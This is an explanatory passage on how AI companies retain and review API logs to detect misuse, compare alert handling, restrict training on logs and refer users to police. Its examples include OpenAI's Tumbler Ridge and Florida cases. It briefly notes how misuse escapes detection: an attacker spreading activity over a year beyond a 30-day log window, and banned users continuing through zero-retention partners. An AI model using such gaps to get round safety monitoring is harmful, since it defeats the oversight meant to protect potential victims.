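The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed at least 30 days of retention as the default and offered zero retention only to eligible customers for a limited time. GitHub says that exemption will end at the end of 2026, after which its customers will need the new system. The guards that act during a conversation apply throughout.

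Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves. At the precision in the example, five out of six alerts would be false. The arrangement works best when someone has stolen a customer's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but it works badly when the customer is misusing the model. After Anthropic's first bans, the scientists on the chikungunya platform kept using Claude through partners with zero retention.

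A 30-day window also limits what any system can find. If an attacker spreads a project evenly over a year, the log will never hold more than about a twelfth of it at once, unless a flag leads the company to keep the data longer. One compromise would be to delete the text after 30 days but keep the scores and account codes, which reveal much less about a person.

### Finding misuse without reading conversations

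Analysts can also study summaries of traffic. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to describe each conversation without private details, then groups similar descriptions. Analysts see only groups large enough that nobody in them stands out. The groups can reveal a hundred accounts producing the same spam, but the minimum size will usually hide a single person planning something unusual.

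OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's stored exchanges. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details. OpenAI can use this information to restrict an account, whereas Anthropic's new system sends its flags to the customer to handle.

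The staff who decide whether to act on an account can't read the exchange that triggered the alert, so they can't check whether it was a false alarm. Customers may share the exchange when they appeal, but a refusal is poor evidence of guilt or innocence, because guilty customers have no reason to share it and innocent ones may be bound by confidentiality.

Even with this privacy, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review. It can also require specific customers to accept storage and human review of flagged content when they use certain models, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

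#### Who may read the logs, and what they may be used for

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff can't read stored business conversations by default. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can get access to it, and a log they can't alter records each time they look. These controls discourage employees from reading out of curiosity. They don't protect the people behind the 500 false alarms in the example, because a reviewer may have a legitimate reason to open their conversations.

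Companies also restrict training on logs. In June, Anthropic promised not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. This seems to allow training guard classifiers on the data. GitHub promises more broadly that Anthropic doesn't train its models on the data, which, taken literally, would rule out training guards on it too. OpenAI doesn't use data from business developers to train or improve its models unless they opt in.

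These limits make it harder to retrain guards on recent traffic every week, as Piet and colleagues did. A company can instead train on synthetic variants of a new attack, which keeps customers' text out of the training set.

### When companies contact the police

The most serious action a company can take after a review is to report the user. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI did not refer users at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

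A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, led OpenAI to change its standard for referring accounts. In February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25. OpenAI confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government that its automated system had detected the suspect's account in June 2025. The company banned the account after human reviewers examined it, but the reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports the same sequence of events.

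Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages and that some wanted to alert the authorities. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference, because the guard had already flagged the account and the employees who read the conversations disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough.

The ban may also have made the user harder to watch, because it ended conversations that could have provided further warnings. The suspect had a second account, which was discovered only later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI has since promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time.

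OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen steeply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the earlier total at about 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI claims to have made over 200 between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate is now at least 25 times higher. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison.

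A Florida case shows a referral working as intended. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them and the company informed the FBI, which alerted local investigators. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), citing the Palm Beach Post, reports that detectives compared the chats with his text messages to the woman. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, gives the same account of the referral and sentence.

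That man had named a target and a deadline, but many cases are less clear. Mint also describes a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. OpenAI's lawyers had argued for more privacy, and the company warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. People who fear such a visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot, and the company would then see fewer of the warnings that referrals depend on.

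Referrals have their own selective-labels problem. If the police intervene and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether they prevented an attack or frightened someone who would never have carried one out. The 200 referrals therefore can't simply be counted as successes or false alarms. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. In those reports, the share of referrals in which police found independent evidence, such as a weapon or threats sent to the victim, would be more useful than the total.
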